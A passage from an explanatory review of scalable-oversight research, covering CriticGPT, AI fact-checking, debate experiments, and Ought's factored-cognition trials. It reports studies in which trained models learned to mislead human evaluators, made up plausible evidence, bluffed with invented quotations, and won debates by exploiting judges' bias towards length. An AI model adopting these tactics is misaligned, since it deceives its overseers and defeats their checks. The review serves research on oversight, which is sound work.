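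Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tried this on code with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to find bugs. Contractors hid subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in the programming language, spent around 50 minutes reviewing each example. CriticGPT caught far more of the hidden bugs than the reviewers did, but it also reported many more bugs that did not exist.

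The researchers then had contractors edit CriticGPT's reviews. On a second set of bugs, which earlier reviewers had already found, the edited reviews were more thorough than reviews people wrote alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's. The edited reviews had fewer false alarms than CriticGPT's but more than people's own. Contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added new ones, so they seem mainly to have filtered its output, which is useful but does little about bugs it misses.

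McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a person had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer alongside its criticism, and in 24 per cent of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second reviewers who saw no criticism gave similarly low ratings to only 6 per cent of "flawless" answers. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the critic's benefit, because the 24 per cent appears to cover only the answers it had flagged. The researchers also did not check independently whether the lower ratings were right, so some could be due to reviewers deferring to the critic.

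None of these experiments trained a model on the improved ratings. McAleese and colleagues assume that catching more bugs would lead to better models, but warn that critics could introduce their own biases, and that consistent biases could make training worse. A person who defers to a critic passes on its systematic errors as if they were human judgements. Elasky and colleagues found an example of how this can happen in one of their AI judges, which did less checking of its own once it had a critic to rely on.

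### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for making advanced AI safe, warns that people who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation may always defer to it. Average accuracy can hide this, as Bridgers (2024) explains in *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about the company's research on helping raters. An assistant may raise the average by helping people when it is right but, when it is wrong, leave them less accurate than they would have been alone.

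Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, measured the two cases separately. People and an AI fact-checker checked the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model. The fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and the researchers used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of its confidence. The fact-checker was right 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 75.1 per cent for people working alone and 80.6 per cent for majority votes among them.

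On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, however, the AI was right only 60.5 per cent of the time, while majority votes among people were right 71.3 per cent of the time. The researchers kept the AI's verdict when it was confident and used people's verdicts on the rest, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. They then showed separate groups of people different parts of the AI's output to see what would help on the low-confidence sentences. Without help, individuals were right on 71.3 per cent of the sentences the AI got right and 61.5 per cent of those it got wrong. The table compares some of the other groups with these unaided individuals.

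| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | Better (79.3) | No clear change (64.0) |
| Verdict only | Better | Slightly worse, perhaps by chance |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | Better (86) | Worse |
| Opposing cases for each verdict | No clear change | No clear change |

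Only the quotations significantly raised overall accuracy on these sentences. The full output helped most when the AI was right but was among the most harmful kinds of help when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. The opposing cases removed the over-reliance that the full output caused, but also its benefit. They were a one-round debate with no replies, and people may have ignored them. Like Parrish and colleagues' judges, these people could look things up themselves and gained more from quotations than from arguments.

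When a larger group rated the 280 low-confidence sentences with the quotations in view, their majority votes were right 84.5 per cent of the time. Combining these votes with the AI's confident verdicts raised overall accuracy from 87.7 per cent for the AI alone to 91.3 per cent. So people can improve on a system that is better than they are if they judge only the cases where it is weak and see its evidence without its conclusion.

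By a later round of the experiment, people from the same pool had become better fact-checkers and were right 82.7 per cent of the time when working alone. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing people the full output with its verdict and confidence lowered their accuracy. Help that works for novices may therefore need replacing as they gain experience.

The method also depends on the AI being unsure when it is wrong. By the published figures, the AI made about 236 mistakes, and roughly 125 of them were in sentences where it was confident, which the method does not send to people. The method measured confidence by the agreement between 50 runs of one model, so an error the model makes consistently looks the same as a correct answer.

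## Judges swayed by presentation, and systems trained to win their approval

The fourth premise is that judges' errors do not favour falsehood consistently enough for a system to learn to exploit them. Experiments so far have hardly tested this, because few of the AI advisers in them had been trained on their judges' verdicts. When a trained system wins verdicts by exploiting a judge's weaknesses rather than by being right, researchers call it judge hacking. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. Judge hacking requires a weakness that changes verdicts and a training process that finds it.

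### Detective stories with altered arguments

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether presentation alone changes verdicts. Each of 369 people judged one debate about a detective story they had not read. One AI debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers of the original story had thought guilty. Each debater described the case, made its accusation and replied to the other. Debaters could interpret the facts of the story but not invent any. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears during a party. The debater accusing the real culprit cites marks in the carpet from a guest's pointed heels, while the other cites the large pockets in a colonel's baggy suit.

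The researchers produced four plain debates, one per story, and 64 altered versions in which one side used a technique aimed at a known bias. In the anchoring versions, that side kept returning to the facts it presented at the start. In the others, it used fallacies such as false dilemmas, added professional-sounding jargon, or argued at greater length. Each technique appeared equally often on the true side and the false side.

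Verdicts shifted towards the altered side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). With only about 75 judges per technique, none of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect on its own, and their estimated effects are too close together to tell which works best.

| Technique | Shift towards the altered side (points) | 95 per cent interval |
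|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

The techniques seem to have helped the second speaker a great deal and the first speaker not at all. Judges chose the first speaker in 71 per cent of the plain debates, 67 per cent of those in which the first speaker used a technique, and 50 per cent of those in which the second speaker did. But only 72 people judged plain debates, so some of this asymmetry could be due to chance.

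The researchers regenerated each altered debate until at least one of six AI judges moved towards the altered side and none moved away. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of changes already screened on AI judges, not of jargon added at random. Training also keeps whatever works on the judge, so this screening makes the experiment somewhat more relevant to training, although the screening was mild and relied on AI judges. The longer arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, so judges may have been responding partly to content.

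A more serious limitation is that the opponent never answered the altered argument. The researchers rewrote only one side's speeches and left the other side's as they were in the plain debate, so if the altered side used a false dilemma, nobody pointed it out. The study therefore shows that judges often fail to discount such techniques on their own, but not that the techniques would still work after the kind of good reply that debate relies on.

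The judges did little better than chance even when the debates were unaltered. According to the published figures, they were right in about 51 per cent of those debates, compared with 84 and 88 per cent in the successful reading experiments, where debaters could prove that a quotation was genuine. Presentation may matter most when judges have little other evidence.

### Who noticed, and who was right

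Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the true side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker, but the true side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 29 per cent on one story to 72 per cent on another, and the true side appears to have spoken first in the two easiest. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of order from the difficulty of the stories. The 8.6-point shift does not have this problem, because both sides received each technique in every story.

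After giving their verdicts, judges answered questions about bias in the debate. Of those who had read an altered debate, 30 per cent correctly named the altered side and 11 per cent also named the technique. These figures may overstate how much they noticed, since 49 per cent of people who read a plain debate also reported bias. People who named the altered side had chosen it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else, but they were no more accurate. Noticing the technique may have protected them, or they may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

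Experience did not help either. Judges familiar with a bias were just as likely to side with the debater exploiting it, and people who knew detective stories well were right less often than people who did not. Judges who rated their confidence six or seven out of seven were right less than half the time, so developers would have gained nothing by keeping only confident verdicts. In the study of unfamiliar technologies, confident verdicts had been more reliable.

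Of the 56 judges who explained their verdict mainly by physical evidence, 77 per cent were right, compared with 46 per cent of the rest. Much of this gap came from the necklace story, where 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with four of the other 16. However, in altered debates, judges who relied on physical evidence sided with the altered side as often as the other judges did.

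### Techniques that work for both sides

A technique can change verdicts without favouring falsehood. The published totals imply that judges chose the altered side about 60 per cent of the time when it was true and about 57 per cent when it was false. If a technique helps both sides equally, both debaters will learn to use it, and the effects should roughly cancel out. Suppose the true side would win 60 per cent of plain debates, but might win only 51 per cent if the liar alone uses jargon. If the honest debater learns to use it too, the figure returns to about 60, so telling the truth is still the better strategy, although the debates become more tiresome to read.

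This reasoning fails for techniques that an honest debater can't copy, such as inventing whatever evidence the argument needs. Liu and colleagues prohibited invented facts, so their experiment left out the techniques most likely to favour a liar. The reasoning also fails if a technique works so well that verdicts hardly depend on which answer is correct. Training would then reward style almost exclusively, even though style favours neither side.

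### Training a model for human approval

The debaters in the detective study used the techniques because their instructions required it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model would learn to mislead people without being told to. They trained models to earn approval and had people evaluate the models' work from before and after training, with no opposing debaters.

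On one task, the model answered two-choice questions from QuALITY, the test used in the reading experiments, and argued for its answer. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one based on people's verdicts in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* and the other on the general preferences of people comparing chatbots online. On the other task, the model wrote short programs. There were too few human ratings of these to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests.

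Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could refer to the story. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. None of them knew whether an output came from before or after training. The table gives percentages before and after training.

| | Stories, reward from debate verdicts | Stories, general reward | Programs |
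|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts | 42.9 to 58.5 | 40.8 to 48.2 | 31.3 to 45.7 |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted | 41.0 to 65.1 | 46.7 to 70.2 | 29.6 to 47.9 |

People approved of the models' work more often after training, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models hardly became more accurate. With the first reward model, evaluators were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time on questions with two options, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

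The judges were no less careful after the model was trained than before. They still used the full three minutes on stories, and they spent slightly longer on programs and wrote slightly more tests. But training had removed the signs of error they relied on. The original model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. The trained model's arguments were consistent, and the evidence it made up was more plausible. Its faulty programs were harder to read and tended to pass the few tests that people wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness instead of approval, the models became more accurate and misled people far less when they were wrong.

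### A dispute about the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examine the code behind these results and argue that the training was unrealistic. The model received only the beginning of each story, roughly a tenth of an average one. They estimate that 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story text. Training could therefore only teach the model to sound right, since the model usually could not find the right answer and the reward models could not recognise it.

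Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training on story questions with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full text. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas it had not improved in the original training. The new run also used a more recent model and let it reason before answering. When they kept those changes but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the story accounts for much of the difference.

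They did not repeat the tests with people or rerun the other two kinds of training. On the programming task, they found that about 30 per cent of the problem descriptions were too long for the model's input, a milder version of the same fault. They accept that training on human feedback gives a system an incentive to mislead people, but they argue that the original experiment reveals little about how often ordinary training produces this result and probably exaggerates the effect.

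The objection doesn't change the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, but it does change what that finding is evidence for. A reward model that cannot see the story is much like a person supervising a system that knows more than they do, so that part of the design is less strange than it looks. But a very capable system will usually have the facts, and can try telling the truth. The model and its rater both had too little of the story in the original experiment, and all of it in the corrected one. Neither experiment tested a model that knows the answer with a rater who does not, which is the case that scalable oversight is meant for.

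### Training debaters against a judge who lacks the story

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* tested this case, with debaters that could read the story and a model judge that could not. The researchers had trained the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, on people's verdicts from two of the reading experiments. Before this training, it was overconfident and agreed with a lone consultant 72 per cent of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time.

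The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates. It generated two versions of each speech, estimated from the judge's later verdicts which version was more likely to win, and learned to prefer that one. They trained a consultant in a similar way, but with no opponent. After training, the debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31 to 67 per cent, and the consultant persuaded the judge about half the time, up from 36 per cent.

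In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points as the debaters improved, while training the consultant made no clear difference. The fully trained debater quoted almost twice as much of the story as it had before training. The consultant quoted less, though this change was barely significant, and 98 per cent of the quotations in its second speech had already appeared in its first.

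The researchers then showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training. The correlation between win rates with the first judge and with GPT-4o was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. This suggests that the consultant had learned to exploit the first judge's quirks, while the debater had learned to argue in a more generally convincing way. Comparing judges is a useful test for judge hacking because it doesn't require knowing the right answers, but it would miss any weakness that both judges share.

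The experiment shows that practised debaters gave this judge better material. It does not show that debate training makes a system choose true answers, because the researchers assigned each debater its answer. The debaters were also small models with little training, and a stronger system might find weaknesses that these did not.

### A solver and a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a much more capable model and let it choose its own answers. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI model provides the ratings that people provide in RLHF. The model they trained was similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge saw each competition mathematics problem in full. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

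In the baseline, the policy wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. In debate, a second copy of the policy criticised the solution before the judge decided. Training improved both roles at once. The solver's reward, r, was the share of eight judgements in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − r.

The researchers measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. If TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right solutions that it rejects, then

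MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and a judge accepts 63 of those and 12 of the 30 wrong ones, for an MCC of about 0.53. If the solver then learns to be more convincing, and the judge accepts 67 of the right solutions and 24 of the wrong ones, approval rises from 75 to 91 per cent but the MCC falls to about 0.25. A developer who saw only the approval rate would think training was going well.

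This is roughly what happened in the baseline, except that the solutions also got worse. The solver's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC and the solver's accuracy fell. The solver's solutions came to rely on an authoritative tone, unjustified shortcuts and remarks to the judge unrelated to the mathematics. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

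With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer and the solver's accuracy did not collapse. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent in the baseline and 77.3 per cent for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between those two. Kenton and colleagues consider the two-point gain less important than the stability. Without an answer key, developers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that does not lose accuracy if they train too long.

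Some of that stability may come from slower learning. To keep debate training stable, the researchers reduced the size of each learning step to a quarter and used only half of each batch of training data to train the solver. A system that learns more slowly may also take longer to find the judge's weaknesses. Slower learning is a less natural explanation for the higher peak, although smaller steps can sometimes raise that too.

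### When the critic exploits the judge

These results depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. A limit of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the debaters. However, a word limit can also keep the critic from fully explaining a real error, since some take more than 150 words to explain.

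Even with the limit, the critic did not become honest. In most runs, the researchers told it to confirm correct solutions and object only to errors that mattered. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later, because conceding earned it nothing. It learned to point out steps that the solver really had skipped, but also to quibble over the wording of problems. Training could also override bad instructions. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, it learned to solve the problems instead, apparently because that was the easier way to win.

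Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its response to 50 words. Judge hacking then increased under both methods, and the critic often bluffed, sometimes with invented quotations. When the solver could reply to the critic, it became almost as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and no reply. However, the researchers disliked that the replies were full of emphatic accusations.

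In a similar experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge got worse. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy. The model could already solve most of them, so it had little left to learn about mathematics. They also report disagreement over whether critics need training. In their own early runs, debate with an untrained critic did no better than the baseline, while another team found that optimising the critic added little.

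A solver can improve while its judge gets worse, as long as a truth advantage remains. Suppose that an aggressive critic gets the judge to reject 95 per cent of wrong solutions and 80 per cent of right ones. If 70 per cent of the solutions are right, the share of correct verdicts is

0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.425,

or less than half. Yet the judge is still four times as likely to accept a right solution as a wrong one, so the solver does best by being right. If the critic became persuasive enough for the judge to reject everything, this incentive would disappear.

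Two other results suggest why models learn so easily to hack judges. A model trained on correct answers does much better on the training problems than on new ones, but when it trains on a judge's verdicts, the reward it earns carries over to new problems much more fully. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge may make similar errors on every problem, so a system has to discover a weakness only once, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics. In a separate test, they trained a critic to persuade the judge of the right verdict, by either attacking or defending the solution. The critic improved slowly, even though the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

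Asking the judge to compare two solutions did not help either. The researchers had hoped that seeing a correct solution would make a wrong one less convincing, but the policy learned to exploit comparisons faster than single ratings. This is a concern for RLHF, which often relies on comparisons.

### From AI judges to people

All of these debate-training experiments used AI judges. The closest experiment with human judges is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, in which debaters used the most persuasive of 16 attempts at each argument. But that method can find only arguments the original model was fairly likely to write, while training can gradually lead a model to arguments it would almost never have written.

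People would probably resist some of what worked on the AI judges. For example, a person is unlikely to accept a proof because it contains a remark about how convinced the judge is. It is less certain that people would resist the influence of length, since length had the largest estimated effect in the detective stories, though the effect was not statistically significant. People also get tired, unlike AI judges.

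Even with human judges, most training verdicts would come from a model that predicts what people would decide. People could catch the errors this model introduces by checking a sample of debates. But the model would also learn errors from the human verdicts it was trained on, and human checkers would tend to make the same mistakes. Wen and colleagues make this point about developers, who often test a model by looking at a few examples and are as easy to mislead as anyone else.

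The mathematics experiments avoided this problem because the researchers had an answer key. They could see that the critic was winning debates it should have lost, so they added a word limit. On a question without a known answer, a critic that wins nearly every debate with long objections might be exploiting the judge or might be right.

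## Whether people can judge a hard question in small parts

A person who can't judge a whole answer may still be able to judge parts of it. Amplification, recursive reward modelling, and forms of debate that narrow a dispute to one step all depend on the fifth premise, which is that hard questions split into parts that people judge correctly and that small errors in the parts do not build up. Most of the experiments with people date from 2018 to 2021, and they went less well than their designers had hoped.

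### The factored cognition hypothesis

Ought's *Factored Cognition* gives the idea its usual name and defines it as breaking sophisticated reasoning tasks into many small, mostly independent ones. The small tasks have to be mostly independent because each person works on one without knowing the larger task. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, ran most of the early experiments.

The hypothesis concerns a particular person and a particular set of questions. A question and its proposed answer form the top of a tree, with subquestions and their answers below, and so on down to questions simple enough to check directly. At each step, the person looks at only one answer and the answers immediately below it.

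- **Weak version:** for every question in the set, the correct answer has a tree in which the person can verify every step, and any tree for a wrong answer contains a step the person would reject.
- **Strong version:** the person can also build the tree, choosing the subquestions without knowing the answer in advance.

If d(s) is the difficulty of a step s for this person, and 1 is the greatest difficulty they can handle, the first half of the weak version requires that

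min over trees T of (max over steps s in T of d(s)) ≤ 1.

In the weak version, at least one tree of subquestions for the correct answer has no step that is too hard for a person. Debate needs only this version, because the debaters search for the tree. Amplification needs the strong version, because a person chooses the subquestions. Neither version limits the tree's size, and that size turned out to matter a great deal in practice.

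### A claim about a film review

An experiment that Ought (2020) describes in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* provides an example. An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and claimed that he was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world even though China had banned the film. The expert supported this with four subclaims:

1. The review emphasises what the film says politically about Chinese history.
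2. It emphasises the film's criticism of Chinese communism.
3. It describes the film's politically charged reception.
4. It expresses excitement that the film is spreading despite the ban.

Each subclaim came with short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. This produced five small questions. In four of them, a judge decided whether the quotations supported a subclaim. In the fifth, a judge decided whether the original claim would be true if all four subclaims were. A judge answering one question saw neither the review nor the other steps.

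The original claim was false, because Ebert was excited that people would see the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The mistake was in the fifth step, since a critic can notice a film's politics and be glad that the film is spreading without being glad that its politics are spreading too. Judges overlooked this, and the second expert could not point it out because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals and no quotation could express the flaw.

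The step was probably not too hard for the judges, since one sentence of explanation might have been enough for them to see the gap. The example therefore counts against these rules more than against the weak hypothesis, but it still shows that a question can look neatly divided while most of its difficulty remains in one part.

### Trees that grew too large

Ought's first experiments came closer to testing the strong version, because people had to split up the questions themselves. Ought (2018) ran seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI and similar organisations. Most sessions used reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and people generally had 90 seconds for each contribution. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few.

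In a second experiment, called Relay, each person worked on a mathematical programming puzzle for ten minutes and left notes for the next person. Participants made 281 attempts on 40 problems and solved four. The average problem got about 70 minutes of work, split across seven attempts, so some may have gone unsolved just for lack of time. Ought treated both experiments as practice and concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

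Sceptics think anyone who has worked in a large company could have predicted these results. People designing a complicated product have to keep explaining things to each other, because the best way to fix a problem in one part is often to change another. Defenders reply that copies of an AI model would not engage in office politics, and that developers could work out a good procedure once and use it for every copy. Both replies are reasonable, but neither explains how a worker who sees only one part would know that another part needs to change.

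In March 2019 Ought switched from producing answers in parts to evaluating them in parts. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that producing an answer to any interesting question took an extremely large tree of sub-questions, and that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. There is also little point in rebuilding the ability to produce good answers from small pieces if an expert or an AI system already has it.

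In the new experiments, two experts read a music review and gave different accounts of what its author thought of the album. One expert was honest and the other tried to mislead the judge, who could read at most 650 characters and ask up to six questions. The experts could not misquote the review. Each question received two answers, one honest and one dishonest, and another judge had to choose between them in the same way.

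These trees also grew too large. After more than two months, 22 people had worked on 195 assignments in one tree without reaching a verdict. Ought had expected good strategies to emerge as people played, but the ones that did were mostly tailored to this game. Ought acknowledged that it had not shown that the method works reliably.

Ought's solution was to have the two experts agree on a single branch to explore and concede the rest. This makes the procedure much more like debate. The verdict then also depends on the honest expert knowing which branch contains the flaw, and the expert can't know this when a false argument is obfuscated.

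### Judging arguments one step at a time

The 2020 experiment, which included the claim about the Chinese film, was smaller and more controlled. Experts wrote arguments for 49 claims about film reviews. About half of the claims were true. Judges gave 2,722 probabilities, with at least four people judging each step. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed. The table shows the results as percentages, using the pass marks that worked best at each level of detail.

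| What judges saw | Claims classified correctly | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55 | 8 | 100 |
| The claim and quotations | 65 | 36 | 82 |
| One step of an argument with subclaims | 69 | 42 | 91 |

Splitting the argument into subclaims seems to have added four percentage points, but that is only a couple of claims, and Ought says the difference is not significant. Judges of the longer arguments also sometimes saw more text. Most of the improvement came with the quotations, as in several of the reading experiments with debate.

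Ought also chose the pass marks after seeing the data, and the results depended heavily on them. With two other settings, the method classified only 59 and 55 per cent of claims correctly. Ought's staff, who knew the purpose of the experiment, wrote the claims and chose ones that suited short arguments.

The researchers examined the method's mistakes under one of the less favourable settings to see why it failed. It wrongly accepted nine claims, and in eight of these cases judges failed to notice that part of the claim had no evidence behind it. It wrongly rejected 12 claims, six of them because the evidence was too ambiguous or indirect to fit into a small argument. For example, a review might spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film innovative without using the word, and no short quotation would show that the film is innovative.

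Other quotations were misleading out of context. One argument claimed that a film was about high school activists, and quoted the review calling them "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The activists were actually immature adults. Several remarks in the review made this clear, including that one of the activists had graduated from college, but these remarks were hard to condense into a short quotation. A judge who read the whole review would probably have found the question easy, so splitting it up made it harder.

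Ought wanted to try larger trees and to let opponents explain their objections, which might have prevented some of these errors. But it wrapped up the experiments at the end of 2019 and went on to build Elicit, a tool for forecasters. In October 2020, its *Judgmental forecasting today* still described factored cognition and debate as "yet unproven approaches".

Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), also at Ought, kept the idea in a different form. Language models did the small tasks, while a person inspected the record of each step, found the one that was failing and improved it, for instance by splitting it further. This is a practical way to build software, but it helps with oversight only if the person can tell which step is failing.

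### Summaries of summaries and critiques of critiques

The largest test of learning from small human judgements came from OpenAI. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise novels. The model summarised short sections, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had a summary of the whole book. People wrote and compared summaries to train the model, but for each summary they needed to read only the section or group of summaries it was based on.

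The researchers then had people read 40 recent books in full and rate the model's summaries. The summaries were generally sensible, and about 5 per cent were as good as ones written by people, but more often they read like lists of events. This shows that people can train a model on a task without ever doing the whole task themselves, although the model's summaries were usually worse than a person's.

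Part of the problem may be that a person judging one section can't know what will matter later. In a detective novel, a good summary of chapter two might leave out the gardener's muddy boots. If the boots turn out to be the key evidence in chapter thirty, people working only from the summaries can't restore that detail. Everyone could judge their own part correctly and the final summary would still omit something essential.

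*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) proposes another way to split up evaluation. If checking an answer is easier than producing one, then checking a critique may be easier than writing one, and checking a critique of a critique may be easier still. People who could not judge an answer directly might then be able to judge a critique several levels up. The researchers tested this with people critiquing other people, people critiquing AI models, and models critiquing each other, and they report encouraging evidence for the approach.

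However, someone who judges a critique of a critique can usually see the answer and the first critique as well. Accuracy could improve simply because several people have worked on the problem, as it would if they had voted. It is also unclear why each further critique should be easier to judge than the last. The critique "line four divides by zero" is easy to check, but the critique that an experiment is unconvincing may be no easier to judge than the experiment. If the first critic misses a flaw, later critics may spend their time on what the first one wrote.

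### How errors build up

Small errors build up over many parts. If 50 independent judgements must all be right, and each has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that the whole answer is right is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36.

Now suppose three people make each judgement independently and the majority decides. A majority is wrong only if at least two of the three are wrong, which has a probability of

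3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012.

The chance that all 50 majority verdicts are right is then about 94 per cent. Tripling the work has almost eliminated the problem.

This works only because the three judges make different mistakes. If a shared bias makes them always err together, the second and third add nothing and the figure goes back to 36 per cent. If half of each judge's errors are shared and half are independent, using three judges raises the figure to about 60 per cent. Adding more judges hardly helps, because the shared errors alone limit the figure to 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent.

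Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the amplification proposal, noticed the same problem in AI systems built from many copies of a weaker one. If a task needs ten copies, each copy has a 1 per cent chance of going badly wrong, and one failure ruins the result, the combined system fails nearly 10 per cent of the time. Because amplification repeats this process, a small chance of failure can grow to near certainty within a few rounds. His solution, reliability amplification, is to run the combined system several times and combine the outputs so that a single failure can't decide the result.

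Taking the majority of three copies reduces the 10 per cent failure rate to 2.6 per cent, which is still worse than the initial 1 per cent. The rate rises to 13 per cent after a second round and 86 per cent after a third. With five copies, the rate is about 0.75 per cent after the first round and keeps falling. But each round multiplies the work by 50, so three rounds take 125,000 basic judgements. AI systems could make that many, but people could check only a small sample.

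Christiano was mainly concerned with rare, random failures in which a system stops trying to do what people want. Voting makes things worse on questions that the system usually gets wrong. If three judges each have an independent 60 per cent chance of being wrong, their majority will be wrong 65 per cent of the time. Christiano treated inputs that reliably cause failure as a separate problem, which he called security amplification.

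Ought's 2020 data suggest that human errors are partly of this kind. For most steps, the judges' average probability was above 50 per cent even when the claim was false. They tended to believe what they read, as people do in lie-detection experiments. A rule based on the median judgement did little better than chance. The best rule rejected a step if roughly the lowest probability any judge gave it was below 23 per cent. Giving one sceptic a veto partly corrects a shared tendency to believe, which a majority vote preserves.

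The veto also blocks some true claims, because they too have to get past the most doubtful judge at every step. The arguments had 4.2 steps on average. If sound steps had passed independently about 81 per cent of the time, roughly 41 per cent of true claims would have been accepted, which is close to the 42 per cent that Ought found. Adding steps gives judges more chances to reject true claims as well as false ones.

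### Research with no clear standard of success

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving, applies these worries to the task many researchers most want AI to do. In the plan they examine, AI agents research how to make the next generation of AI safe. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system is secretly pursuing its own goals. People then use the assessment to decide whether to deploy that system.

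Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, which don't. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. People reliably recognise a bus in a photograph, even though nobody can fully define what one looks like. On other fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the ether, despite a lack of evidence for it. Experiments eventually corrected that error, but a developer who wrongly judges a dangerous system to be safe may find out only after deploying it.

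Splitting a safety assessment into parts does not remove the fuzzy judgements. For example, people might still have to decide how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to whether a real system is misaligned. Experts may disagree about this, and if they get it wrong, every conclusion that relies on the experiment could be wrong too.

Errors in judging the parts would add up quickly. If people judged each part correctly 80 per cent of the time, and their errors were independent, they would get ten parts all right only 11 per cent of the time. Taking the majority view of three people on each part would raise that to 33 per cent.

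The real rate would be hard to measure, because experimenters would often have only expert opinion to compare the judgements with, and experts can share a mistake. In 1880, for example, most physicists believed in the ether.

### Evidence that does not simply add up

Bowkis and colleagues also argue that people could judge every part of an assessment correctly and still combine the parts wrongly. They imagine ten papers that each give evidence of a new system's safety but all rely on the same theory of how AI models behave.

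To put numbers on this, suppose a reviewer starts out thinking that the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the system is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds of safety rise to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to one, and the probability that the system is unsafe falls to about 0.1 per cent. Now suppose there is still a 20 per cent chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers are worthless as evidence. The probability that the system is unsafe is then

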